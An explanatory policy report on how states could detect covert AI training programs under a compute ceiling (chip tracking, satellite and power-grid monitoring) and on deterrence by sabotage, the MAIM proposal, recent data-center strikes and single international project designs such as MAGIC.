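A covert program is a hidden effort, usually by a state, to train AI above the ceiling. Other governments have to detect it from outside before the training finishes.

### What a covert program needs

A covert program needs chips, power, cooling, skilled people, data and time. Any of these could reveal it, though some leave much better evidence than others.

Chips are probably the best lead, because they come from few factories and leave a trail of sales. Even small diversions can be detected. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records, trade data and corporate records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions. It also traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million to Hong Kong and China. A secret military program would probably leave fewer public records. Koopmanschap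 and Barten treat the approximately one million unaccounted-for chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Power is easier to get than chips. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, Epoch AI considers a US national project drawing 7.4 gigawatts and expects chips to limit it well before electricity does. But chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large site needs cooling equipment, which can be visible from above.

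A program also needs electricians, builders, technicians and people who know how to train large models. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers, and two would monitor where AI researchers work. The United Nations lists whistleblower protection among its verification methods because employees can confirm or contradict what their employer says. But the Soviet biological weapons program employed tens of thousands of people and still hid its true scale for 14 years, so a smaller AI program might stay secret for just as long.

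Data traffic gives inspectors the least evidence, because a training run's heavy traffic stays inside the data center and the traffic crossing the outside connection is modest and irregular.

The longer a covert program runs, the more likely other governments are to discover it, since every month is another chance for someone to talk or for a satellite to pass over. If they had a 10% chance of detecting one in any given year, they would find a ten-year program about 65% of the time but a ten-month program only about 8% of the time.

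### Detection by facility size

Koopmanschap and Barten use "breaking point" for the facility size or compute level below which an enforcement measure stops working. They expect the search for hidden data centers to fail before chip tracking or checks on declared sites do. A smaller site looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more such buildings to confuse it with.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | Cooling visible from outside | How many similar sites exist |
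|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual on a building this small | 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of US businesses with similar loads |

They conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding the larger one would be difficult.

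The 10 MW figure rests on very little evidence from one open-source project by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. The classifier found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the detection threshold could lie anywhere in that range. Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites, since a classifier that found half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do much better.

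Other sensors fill some of the gaps. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can close its airspace. Instruments that pick up vibration or noise from cooling equipment might confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, so they are of little use for searching a whole country.

How these limits affect a ceiling depends on the compute cap. At 40% of peak speed, a site with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, but only about three days to reach 10^24, the lowest. Satellites could therefore contribute much to enforcing the high cap, but only against a state that builds a single site and does little to hide it.

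### Training across many sites

Distributed training makes a secret program harder to find, because its chips no longer have to be in one place. In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections to the model after every batch of data, so developers put them in one building with very fast links. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes and continue from the result. This requires exchanging far less data than ordinary training, so the sites can be far apart.

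When training is split across sites, each site needs enough memory for a copy of the model, and combining copies that have diverged wastes some of the computation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that large distributed runs are feasible despite this loss, and recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking and financial investigation as countermeasures.

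Using many sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. If they had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, they would find at least one of fifty sites 92% of the time. But if every site uses the same disguise and it works everywhere, finding any of the fifty may be hardly easier than finding a single site. Still, one discovery could expose the staff, suppliers and network links of the others.

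### Searching the power grid

Small sites are hard to see from space, but they use a lot of electricity. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether a country could find them through its power grid. The smallest site considered has 16 H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep undeclared. The chips and their servers draw about 16 kW, and cooling brings the total to about 26 kW, roughly what 20 American homes use.

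That is far too much for a house, which leaves commercial and industrial customers. Of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, about 943,000 average more than 25 kW. Most of these use much more power during working hours than at night, while a training site runs around the clock. Parshall measures how steady a building's power use is with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. In a sample of 796 buildings averaging at least 50 kW, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. A utility could flag customers with load factors that high for a visit.

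Grid operators can also compare the electricity entering a local line with the total on the customers' meters. If the two don't match, someone may be taking power without a meter. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year, and it cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that at the peak some 4,000 growing sites each drew 20 to 40 kW. This is fairly good evidence that a utility can find loads the size of a 16-chip site when it looks for them.

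A site that shares a meter with a much larger power user is harder to find. Parshall assumes that the larger user must draw at least five times as much power as the site, or the increase would stand out, and counts about 235,000 places in the United States that could contain a 16-chip site. Inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. If $N$ places could contain a site and $k$ of them do, the number of visits needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is

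$$n \approx N\left(1-0.05^{1/k}\right)$$

Parshall gives the inspectors two years. The table shows how many visits they would need to make each year. The worst case allows for small sites inside facilities that use much more power.

| Training run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Visits per year | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,000 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,600 | 6,700 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

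The US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year. A search for secret training sites on that scale would be expensive but not absurd. Larger training runs are easier to catch because they need more sites.

The smallest training runs are the hardest to detect, so a low cap is harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that a single 16-chip site could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two years. To have a 95% chance of finding one such site among 235,000 in that time, inspectors would have to visit 95% of them, or about 112,000 a year. Random inspections could support a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP, but would work very poorly for a cap of 10^24.

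Parshall also assumes that inspectors recognize a hidden site whenever they visit one. If they missed half of the hidden sites they visited, they would need roughly twice as many visits. The analysis leaves out electricity generated off the grid. More efficient chips could also cut the smallest site's load from 26 kW to about 15 kW.

### When the state controls the meters

The most important limit is that whoever uses the readings must be able to trust them. Parshall's conclusions apply to a government looking for private violators in its own country, where it can rely on the utilities and send inspectors anywhere. A state running a covert program controls its own grid data, so foreign inspectors have no particular reason to believe the records they receive.

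States could ask to install their own meters on a rival's power grid, but they would need access to much of it, and the readings could reveal military secrets.

Foreign inspectors would also get far fewer visits. Scher and colleagues' treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections per country each year. If inspectors spent 40 visits over two years on random searches, they would have about a 2% chance of finding one of 131 sites among 235,000. With odds this low, challenge inspections, which are meant for places that already look suspicious, depend almost entirely on good intelligence from defectors, intercepted messages and satellites.

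Grid monitoring is therefore most useful for helping a government keep its own side of a deal. The United States could use it to stop an American company from training in secret, and China could do the same with its own companies. Neither government could rely on it to rule out a program run by the other's army.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

If governments can't be sure of finding every chip, they need to know how much damage the missing ones could do. The AI Futures Project tried to estimate this for Plan A. The argument goes roughly as follows:

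1. When the deal begins in 2029, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents, and about half of them are working on AI research and development.
2. Large data centers are hard to hide, and investigators can trace most other chips through sales records. Astral Codex Ten reports that the project expects governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips.
3. China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. A passage quoted in the discussion of the project's *Additional research for Plan A* gives an 80% chance that it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States finding unambiguous evidence.
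4. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert program, that program has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the total.
5. With so few chips, it would need more than a decade to reach an AI that could give China a decisive advantage.

The project's numbers aren't quite consistent. If governments located 98.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents, 3 million would be missing, six times as many as the covert program has. China wouldn't necessarily control all of them, since some might belong to small owners around the world. But the project's median estimate of what China could divert, before accounting for the chance of detection, was 1.5 million, still three times the number in the scenario.

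Half a million chips doesn't look like a cautious assumption today. Based on Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had probably moved more than that into China by the end of 2025. Many of those chips may be in ordinary commercial data centers, and some will have worn out by 2029. But a Chinese government planning to cheat could start with about as many chips as the scenario assumes.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the case for Plan A, say that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare. This suggests that most chips are easy to find if the governments hosting them cooperate, but it does not help inspectors find a few sites that a government leaves off its list.

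### Why a decade?

One reader of *AI 2040* asked why a covert program would need more than ten years to do what looks like one year of work. In the scenario, the deal stops companies about a year before they would have built superintelligence, and it makes nearly all research public. An author replied that progress depends mainly on compute, and that the covert program would have very little.

A rough calculation can test this. Suppose that companies with 100 million H100-equivalents would need one more year to reach superintelligence. If research speed were proportional to compute, a program with 500,000 would need 200 years. But experiments have diminishing returns. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of a pause between two rival countries, assumes that four times as much research compute only doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption,

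$$T = \sqrt{\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{K}}$$

where $K$ is the number of hidden H100-equivalents and $T$ is the time needed in years. With 500,000, $T$ is about 14 years, in line with the project's claim of more than a decade.

The answer changes a lot if better algorithms reach the covert program. The table shows the results if they make each hidden chip 50% more effective every year, the rate Parshall takes from Rahman for a strict treaty, or three times as effective each year, which is roughly today's rate.

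| Hidden H100-equivalents | Same algorithms | 50% better each year | Three times better each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 14 years | 7 years | 4 years |
| 1.5 million | 8 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 3 million | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years |

These numbers are illustrative. They rely on an assumed square-root rule and leave out growth in the racing companies' own compute during their final year, which would make the covert program look slower. But they suggest that a decade of safety requires both a small hidden stock and slow progress in algorithms. If either condition fails, the program could finish well before Plan A hands any powers to AI in about 2040.

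### Leaked algorithms, stolen weights and AI researchers

The AI Futures Project recognizes that algorithms leak, and its Plan A would publish them. The plan would get most AI progress from adding chips, because a covert program could use a published method but would still need to obtain the chips. Companies would also have less reason to look for better algorithms if they had to share them with competitors. One reader supported the plan by arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a program with few chips would gain little from it. That may be right, but it would have to stay true for ten years for Plan A to work. A single method that worked well on small clusters could undo much of the advantage of having more chips.

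Another reader proposed that the American and Chinese governments restrict research instead, with each posting officials in the other's laboratories. This might keep a dangerous algorithm away from everyone else. But a third reader pointed out that both governments would then have it, and that they are the two actors best able to use it in secret.

A secret program could instead steal the weights of a finished model and avoid the cost of training one. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that AI companies cannot, for cultural and economic reasons, adopt the security that superintelligence would require. Theft doesn't always take sophisticated tools. The Cipher Brief describes the case of Ding, a Google employee accused of taking company secrets while working for one Chinese AI company and founding another. Google detected unauthorized uploads in December 2023.

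Under Plan A, theft would matter less than it does now, because Chinese companies would be training models up to the same ceiling. The Chinese government could probably get weights from one of them without stealing them. A covert program would therefore probably start at the ceiling, not several years behind it.

The program could then use its models as researchers. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, as one reader assumed, 500,000 H100-equivalents could run roughly half a million human-level AIs at human speed. That is many more researchers than any AI company employs. But AI research also needs chips for experiments, and chips running the AI researchers can't be used to test their ideas, so the program would probably have far more ideas than it could try.

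This makes the starting date very important. An author of the plan wrote that covert programs would be much more worrying if the deal began after AI could already automate coding, and that the scenario looks good partly because its deal begins a year earlier. The author added that team members had different intuitions about covert programs and remained very uncertain. If governments wait to sign a deal until AI can do most AI research, they can't count on a decade of warning.

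### Hidden chips and seized ones

Breakout time also depends on where the ceiling is. A program with 500,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed could reach 10^27 FLOP in about two months. The same program would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty, in under an hour and a half. The decade in Plan A is the time needed to get from very capable legal models to a decisive advantage, so it is little help in estimating how soon a program could exceed a compute cap.

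Gan models a larger violation, in which a country resumes development with much more than a hidden stock of chips. In the model, a country six months behind a leader that has stopped takes 12 months to catch up, because it initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work and has less to copy as it gets closer. If it has as much compute as the leader, it takes only 4.4 months. These numbers come from an invented example, but they illustrate how quickly a close rival might catch up.

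The time a rival needs to catch up gets shorter during a pause if both countries keep building data centers. In Gan's main example, compute doubles every six months, so this time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six months after two years. The rival has more chips to use when it breaks the deal, even though its models haven't improved. Given the assumed costs of monitoring, a voluntary agreement stops being worthwhile to at least one country after about 19 months. Halving those costs would extend this to nearly 32 months, and verified safety research by both countries would extend it to about 25. Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years, which is longer than any of these periods.

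Under Plan A, building more declared data centers makes a hidden stock of chips less important, because 500,000 H100-equivalents are a smaller share of a larger total. But it also gives each government more chips to seize if it decides to leave the deal. Tom Davidson, a critic quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, calls this extra compute "dry tinder." A treaty that stopped chip production would avoid this buildup, but hidden chips would then be a larger share of the total. In choosing how fast to build, governments would have to decide whether they fear a secret program more than a rival that expels the inspectors and uses its declared data centers for training.

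## Deterrence by sabotage or force

Sanctions against a state that breaks the ceiling take time to have an effect, while a large training run can finish in months. Deterrence by sabotage relies on a faster threat. A state stays below the ceiling because it expects its rivals to disable any project that exceeds it.

A threat of sabotage or force can deter a state in two ways. Deterrence by denial persuades the state that its project would fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that it would end up worse off even if the project succeeded. Threatening to disable the data center that trains a forbidden model is denial, and threatening to attack the country's ports is punishment. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that denial is often less escalatory but may not deter anyone unless it makes failure almost certain.

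### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state races for superintelligence in order to dominate the others, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that states that expect this will hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). The argument needs four premises:

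1. Rivals can see the project and recognize the danger.
2. They can disable it.
3. They would rather attack than let the other state overtake them.
4. They can attack without starting a wider war.

A simple inequality shows how the premises depend on each other. Attacking makes sense for a state only if

$$q \times s \times H > w \times W$$

where $q$ is the probability that the project is as dangerous as it looks, $s$ is the probability that an attack stops it for long enough, $H$ is the harm the state expects if the project succeeds, $w$ is the probability that the attack leads to war, and $W$ is the cost of that war. Suppose that being overtaken would be as bad as the war, and that an attack has a 50% chance of working. A state that is 90% sure of the danger should then attack if the risk of war is below 45%. If it is only 30% sure, the risk must be below 15%.

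The attacks would follow an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. The lower steps give the other side a chance to back down. To keep a conflict from spreading, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to discuss their red lines, build data centers far from cities, accept inspections and avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that look like preparation for a race.

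Under MAIM, states threaten to attack a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas under MAD they threaten to retaliate after being attacked. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) complain that critics often overlook this difference. They point out that MAIM doesn't require a state to survive a first strike, and that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out.

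Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* estimates probabilities for a scenario in which the United States leads in AI. It gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied together, these give about 25%, which is high enough for both governments to take this kind of deterrence seriously but far too low for a ceiling to depend on it.

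### Seeing the danger in time

A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could creep toward superintelligence without taking a step big enough to justify an attack. A co-author of the original paper replied under the article that there is at least one clear red line: a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement.

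MIRI objects that that is about the latest point at which a rival could react, and that the final stretch might go too fast for anyone to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from fully automated research to superintelligence at months to years. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have said that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

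That example offers only limited reassurance, because a state knows when it is attacking a power grid but may not know which improvement to its own AI will alarm its rivals.

Evidence of a rival's progress will also be poor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centers, the easiest things to watch, may reveal little about better algorithms. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with R1, a strong model that needed much less hardware than American ones. The United States might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was racing to superintelligence.

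False alarms are a serious problem when the real danger is rare. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of being close to superintelligence in a given year, and intelligence agencies would raise the alarm in 80% of real cases and 10% of harmless ones. Only about 30% of alarms would be correct, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that was not close to superintelligence.

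### Disabling a project for long enough

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier AI is easy to sabotage. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and too hot to put underground easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Mazarr disagrees in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

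The lower the ceiling, the more chips an attacker would have to destroy. If an attack destroyed 90% of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 170,000 could still reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest proposed compute cap, in less than six months at 40% of peak speed. To keep OpenAI below that cap for a year, an attacker would have to destroy about 95% and prevent the company from renting or buying replacements. Destroying chips to enforce the lowest proposed cap, 10^24 FLOP, would be hopeless, because almost any surviving cluster could reach it.

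Training runs are also easy to resume, so a developer whose run is attacked may lose only the work since the last good checkpoint. Once training is finished, destroying the data center does little harm to the model unless every copy of the weights was inside.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that stealing a rival's weights is a kind of maiming, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. That makes sense if the goal is to prevent domination, but theft undermines a ceiling because it gives a second government a model above the limit.

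MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides kept going, but more slowly. Two games with few players are weak evidence, but they fit the view that sabotage is better at delaying AI than at stopping it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state determined to race. The threat would make that state spend money on protection and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. If it hardened its data centers and refused to talk, everyone would know what it intended. These effects could slow a race, but a ceiling fails as soon as one project exceeds it.

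### What past attacks achieved

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. Iraq never rebuilt it. Supporters of the raid argue that it kept Saddam Hussein from making plutonium for a bomb. Critics answer that the reactor was poorly suited to this and that French technicians and international inspectors would have monitored it. After the raid, Iraq turned to secret enrichment work that inspectors missed for years, and its nuclear staff grew from hundreds to thousands. Iraq still had no bomb by 1991, so the raid may have delayed one by years, but it also made the program harder to detect.

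Stuxnet was a computer worm that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. MIRI estimates that the worm affected about 11% of the centrifuges. Iran replaced the broken machines within months, and its output of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of how long the attack delayed Iran's enrichment program range from almost no time to about two years. Iran also built up its own cyber forces, and hackers linked to Iran later attacked American banks and the Saudi oil company Aramco.

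In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, including the underground plant at Fordow. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had set the program back a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. In July Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade. The bombing damaged the known plants but left other governments knowing less about the rest of the program.

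The United States and Israel attacked again only eight months later, on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites were again among the targets. The war showed no sign of ending in September, according to *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026), so it is too early to say how much delay the second round of attacks caused.

Some targets never rebuild, as with the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. But Syria had one building and a foreign supplier, which makes it a poor model for a country with its own AI industry and thousands of people who know how to train models.

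### Data centers as targets

Iran attacked data centers during the 2026 war. In March its drones hit Amazon's cloud sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, causing structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. Drones struck Amazon in Bahrain again in April. In July Iran said it had destroyed the company's main hub there with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

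About six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore several of the sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). The Bahrain region was effectively offline, and in the Emirates the company could not recover data in one of its three zones (Haranas, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). Amazon designs its zones to back each other up, but the attacks damaged several at once. By September, the Emirates was revising its plans for AI data centers, according to Tangermann.

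These attacks are good evidence for the second premise of MAIM, at least for buildings within range of a hostile state. A country much weaker than the United States used drones to put large American-owned data centers out of action for months. But a developer that keeps its weights in two distant places would lose chips in such an attack and still have the model. Amazon lost the data that customers kept only in the damaged zone, and it had urged customers in March to move their work to other regions and use remote backups.

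The attacks are much weaker evidence about a conflict between the United States and China. Iran was already at war, and it hit American property in small neighboring countries, not on American soil.

### Nuclear-armed targets

Unlike Iraq, Iran and Syria, the states most able to build superintelligence have nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even a non-explosive attack on American AI might risk nuclear war. Chinese leaders might prefer the risks of American superintelligence to that risk.

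Limited attacks between nuclear powers don't always escalate uncontrollably. India and Pakistan exchanged air and missile strikes for four days in May 2025 and then stopped. But neither country was trying to prevent the other from gaining lasting control over it, which would be the purpose of attacking a superintelligence project.

Repeated attacks increase the risk of war. If each attack delayed a rival by six months and had a 5% chance of starting a major war, holding the rival back for ten years would take 20 attacks and carry a 64% chance of starting one.

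Mazarr argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals attacked could prevent them from attacking. Rivals would therefore have a reason to strike early, when their evidence is weakest. If each government expects the other to think this way, it may attack first out of fear of being attacked. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

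Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. States already spy on each other's AI projects and prepare cyberattacks, and agreed red lines and inspections would make those practices safer. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks governments could simply choose to avoid the problem, but it defends red lines and inspections better than it defends the threat of sabotage or force.

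Mazarr doubts the third premise too. He thinks superintelligence will probably arrive gradually and at different times in different fields, so there may never be a moment when one country is about to dominate the others. Chinese experts mostly seem to see the competition that way. If Mazarr is right, neither government will want to start a war over a training run. Sabotage would then be less likely, but the threat of it would no longer deter developers.

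### Supporting an agreement or replacing one

MAIM on its own does not set a capability ceiling, because states are most alarmed by a rival pulling far ahead. If the United States and China advanced side by side, neither would have much reason to attack out of fear of domination, and both could pass any level of capability. The risk that the other side might lose control of its AI would still be a reason to attack, but only for a state that took that risk seriously.

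An agreement changes what the threat can do because the parties write down the line in advance, so a violator can't claim not to have known about it. Inspectors supply evidence that other governments can examine, which raises $q$ in the inequality above. Both sides also accept the same limit. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own, but would be more willing to negotiate if China offered to slow down as well.

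Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows force as a last resort, after diplomacy and sanctions. The idea has a longer history at MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries enforcing a moratorium should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to an agreement. Governments won't open their data centers to a rival without a strong reason, and the prospect of sabotage might give them one. MIRI finds this circular, because a state is supposed to use the threat to win the right to inspect, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening things it can already see, such as ordinary data centers or targets unrelated to AI, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

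MIRI would instead move the red line much earlier, to advanced chipmaking or to the large concentrations of chips that frontier training needs. These are easier to watch and disable, and an attacker would have more time. But governments would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. They would also have to be ready to attack a facility that has not yet trained anything dangerous, which would be harder to justify to their own citizens.

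*Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes another option, a strategy called "Deterrence" from a RAND paper on American strategy. The United States would stop its own frontier development above set thresholds and use all its power to prevent foreign programs, destroying them if necessary. The paper presents seven strategies and recommends keeping options open instead of committing to any of them. Stopping its own work would at least answer the charge that the United States wanted a monopoly. But China would not have agreed to the limit, so the plan might succeed against a smaller country but lead to war with China.

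Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each disperse, conceal and harden its data centers so that an attack would achieve little. This might well make war less likely, but it would also make a ceiling almost impossible to verify, because inspectors could no longer be sure they had found all the chips. Governments that want a ceiling would have to keep their large data centers visible, and therefore somewhat vulnerable.

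### Plan A's exposed data centers

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's Plan A deliberately puts new data centers where the rival government can destroy them, creating "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". The threat is meant to deter a government from seizing its declared data centers and racing to build more capable AI.

A threat to attack data centers is more credible when they are exposed. The attacker knows where they are and doesn't have to strike a city or fight through air defenses. If the sites are remote, few people would die. The attacker could also threaten to start with a single site, which is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a country's whole AI industry over one violation.

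Threatening to attack a country's declared data centers works by denial only against violations at those sites. Against a covert program elsewhere, the threat works as punishment, because a government that was caught would lose the computing it uses openly. That could be a heavy penalty in the 2030s, when much of its economy might run on AI. But the same dependence would make the attack more dangerous, because shutting down hospitals, banks and factories might look like the start of a full-scale war even if nobody died at the data center.

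Whether the arrangement is stable depends on what a country gains by striking first. In a nuclear crisis, a first strike might destroy the other side's missiles before it can use them. Destroying data centers would leave the other side able to strike back, because its weapons are somewhere else. Each side could therefore take time to check a warning before acting. This advantage disappears if the armed forces come to depend on AI running in the exposed data centers, because a first strike would then also weaken the other side's defenses. Keeping military systems out of those buildings would help, but inspectors would then have to deal with a separate set of military data centers.

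Hidden chips are also a source of instability. If the two sides destroyed every chip that Plan A expects governments to locate, about 3 million H100-equivalents would remain. A covert program with 500,000 would then have about 17% of the world's computing power, and one with 1.5 million would have half. A cheating government might be tempted to provoke an exchange of strikes to gain this larger share. But it would still have too few chips to advance quickly, and its rival would still have missiles, so this looks like a desperate gamble.

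Data centers that a rival can easily hit may also be within reach of smaller states and armed groups. Iranian drones disabled Amazon's sites in the Gulf. If an unidentified drone destroyed a Chinese data center during a dispute with the United States, Beijing might blame Washington and retaliate against American data centers. Attribution matters much more for physical strikes than for covert sabotage, so the two governments would need air defenses that can stop a small attack but not a large one, and a way to investigate together before either responds.

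## A single international AI project

Under a single international project, a treaty would allow only one jointly governed body to train frontier models. Most proposals for a ceiling instead assume that several countries and companies will keep building these models and watching one another.

People sometimes call a single international AI project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, but CERN doesn't stop anyone else from doing physics. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) point out in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that CERN controls its technology by concentrating equipment in one place. Any country that could afford a rival collider would be free to build it. Several companies already have enough chips for frontier AI, so without a ban on frontier development elsewhere, a shared research center would be one more developer. It might do valuable safety research,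 but it would not enforce a ceiling.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that a US congressional commission called in 2024 for a national program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Such a program could end the race between American companies but would probably intensify the race with China.

### Why one project might be easier to police

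The enforcement argument dates from 1946, when the US State Department asked five consultants how to control atomic energy. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded that inspecting national programs would not work.

If only an international agency may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation. In the report's words, it is "not the motive but the operation which is illegal." If countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to find out what each mine's uranium was for.

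The same reasoning applies to training runs. Suppose that developers carry out 200 legal large runs a year and a cheat carries out one illegal run. If inspectors' tests catch 90% of illegal runs and wrongly flag 5% of legal ones, they will produce about eleven false alarms for every illegal run they catch. A guilty government could plausibly claim that its own result was a false alarm. If only the project may do large runs, inspectors need only show that a large run took place outside it.

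Restricting large training runs to a single international project would help less with AI than a similar monopoly would have with uranium, because data centers outside the project would still run finished models for customers. Inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training, but they would no longer have to judge whether a large training run stayed within its limits. Power meters work best where owners have promised not to train at all, so they would become more useful.

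The 1946 report also proposed that the agency's own scientists do much of the inspecting. They would understand the technology better than a police force, and the agency could choose methods that were easy to audit. An AI project could likewise build its data centers with cameras, reliable logs and slow external connections from the start. Researchers from member countries would work together, so each government would have people inside the project who could notice a violation.

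### MAGIC and Intelsat for AGI

Hausenloy and colleagues propose a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do. Member countries would require cloud companies to block training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and would withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to join. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best at the time and look for safer designs. It would build more capable models only after showing that the existing ones were safe.

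Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses the satellite consortium Intelsat as its model. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964, two years after Congress passed the law that led to it. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, but it needed votes from other members for important decisions. Intelsat put its first satellite into orbit in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969. The United States agreed to renegotiate later in return for favorable initial terms, and its vote was capped at 40% from 1973, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

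| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Open to all countries; the US and China could lead | Nine founders: the US, UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Others, including China, could buy shares |
| Voting | Not specified | US has 52% of shares; major decisions need two-thirds of votes and of founders |
| Location | Neutral site, such as Singapore | Half the computing in the US, half in other founding countries |
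| Training elsewhere | Banned above 10^24 FLOP | Needs the project's approval above 10^27 FLOP |
| Security | No internet connection; vetted staff in separate teams | Encrypted weights split among founders; kill switches in data centers |
| Benefits | Shared among members, starting with scientific and medical discoveries | Profits for investors; some profits and model access for outsiders who comply |

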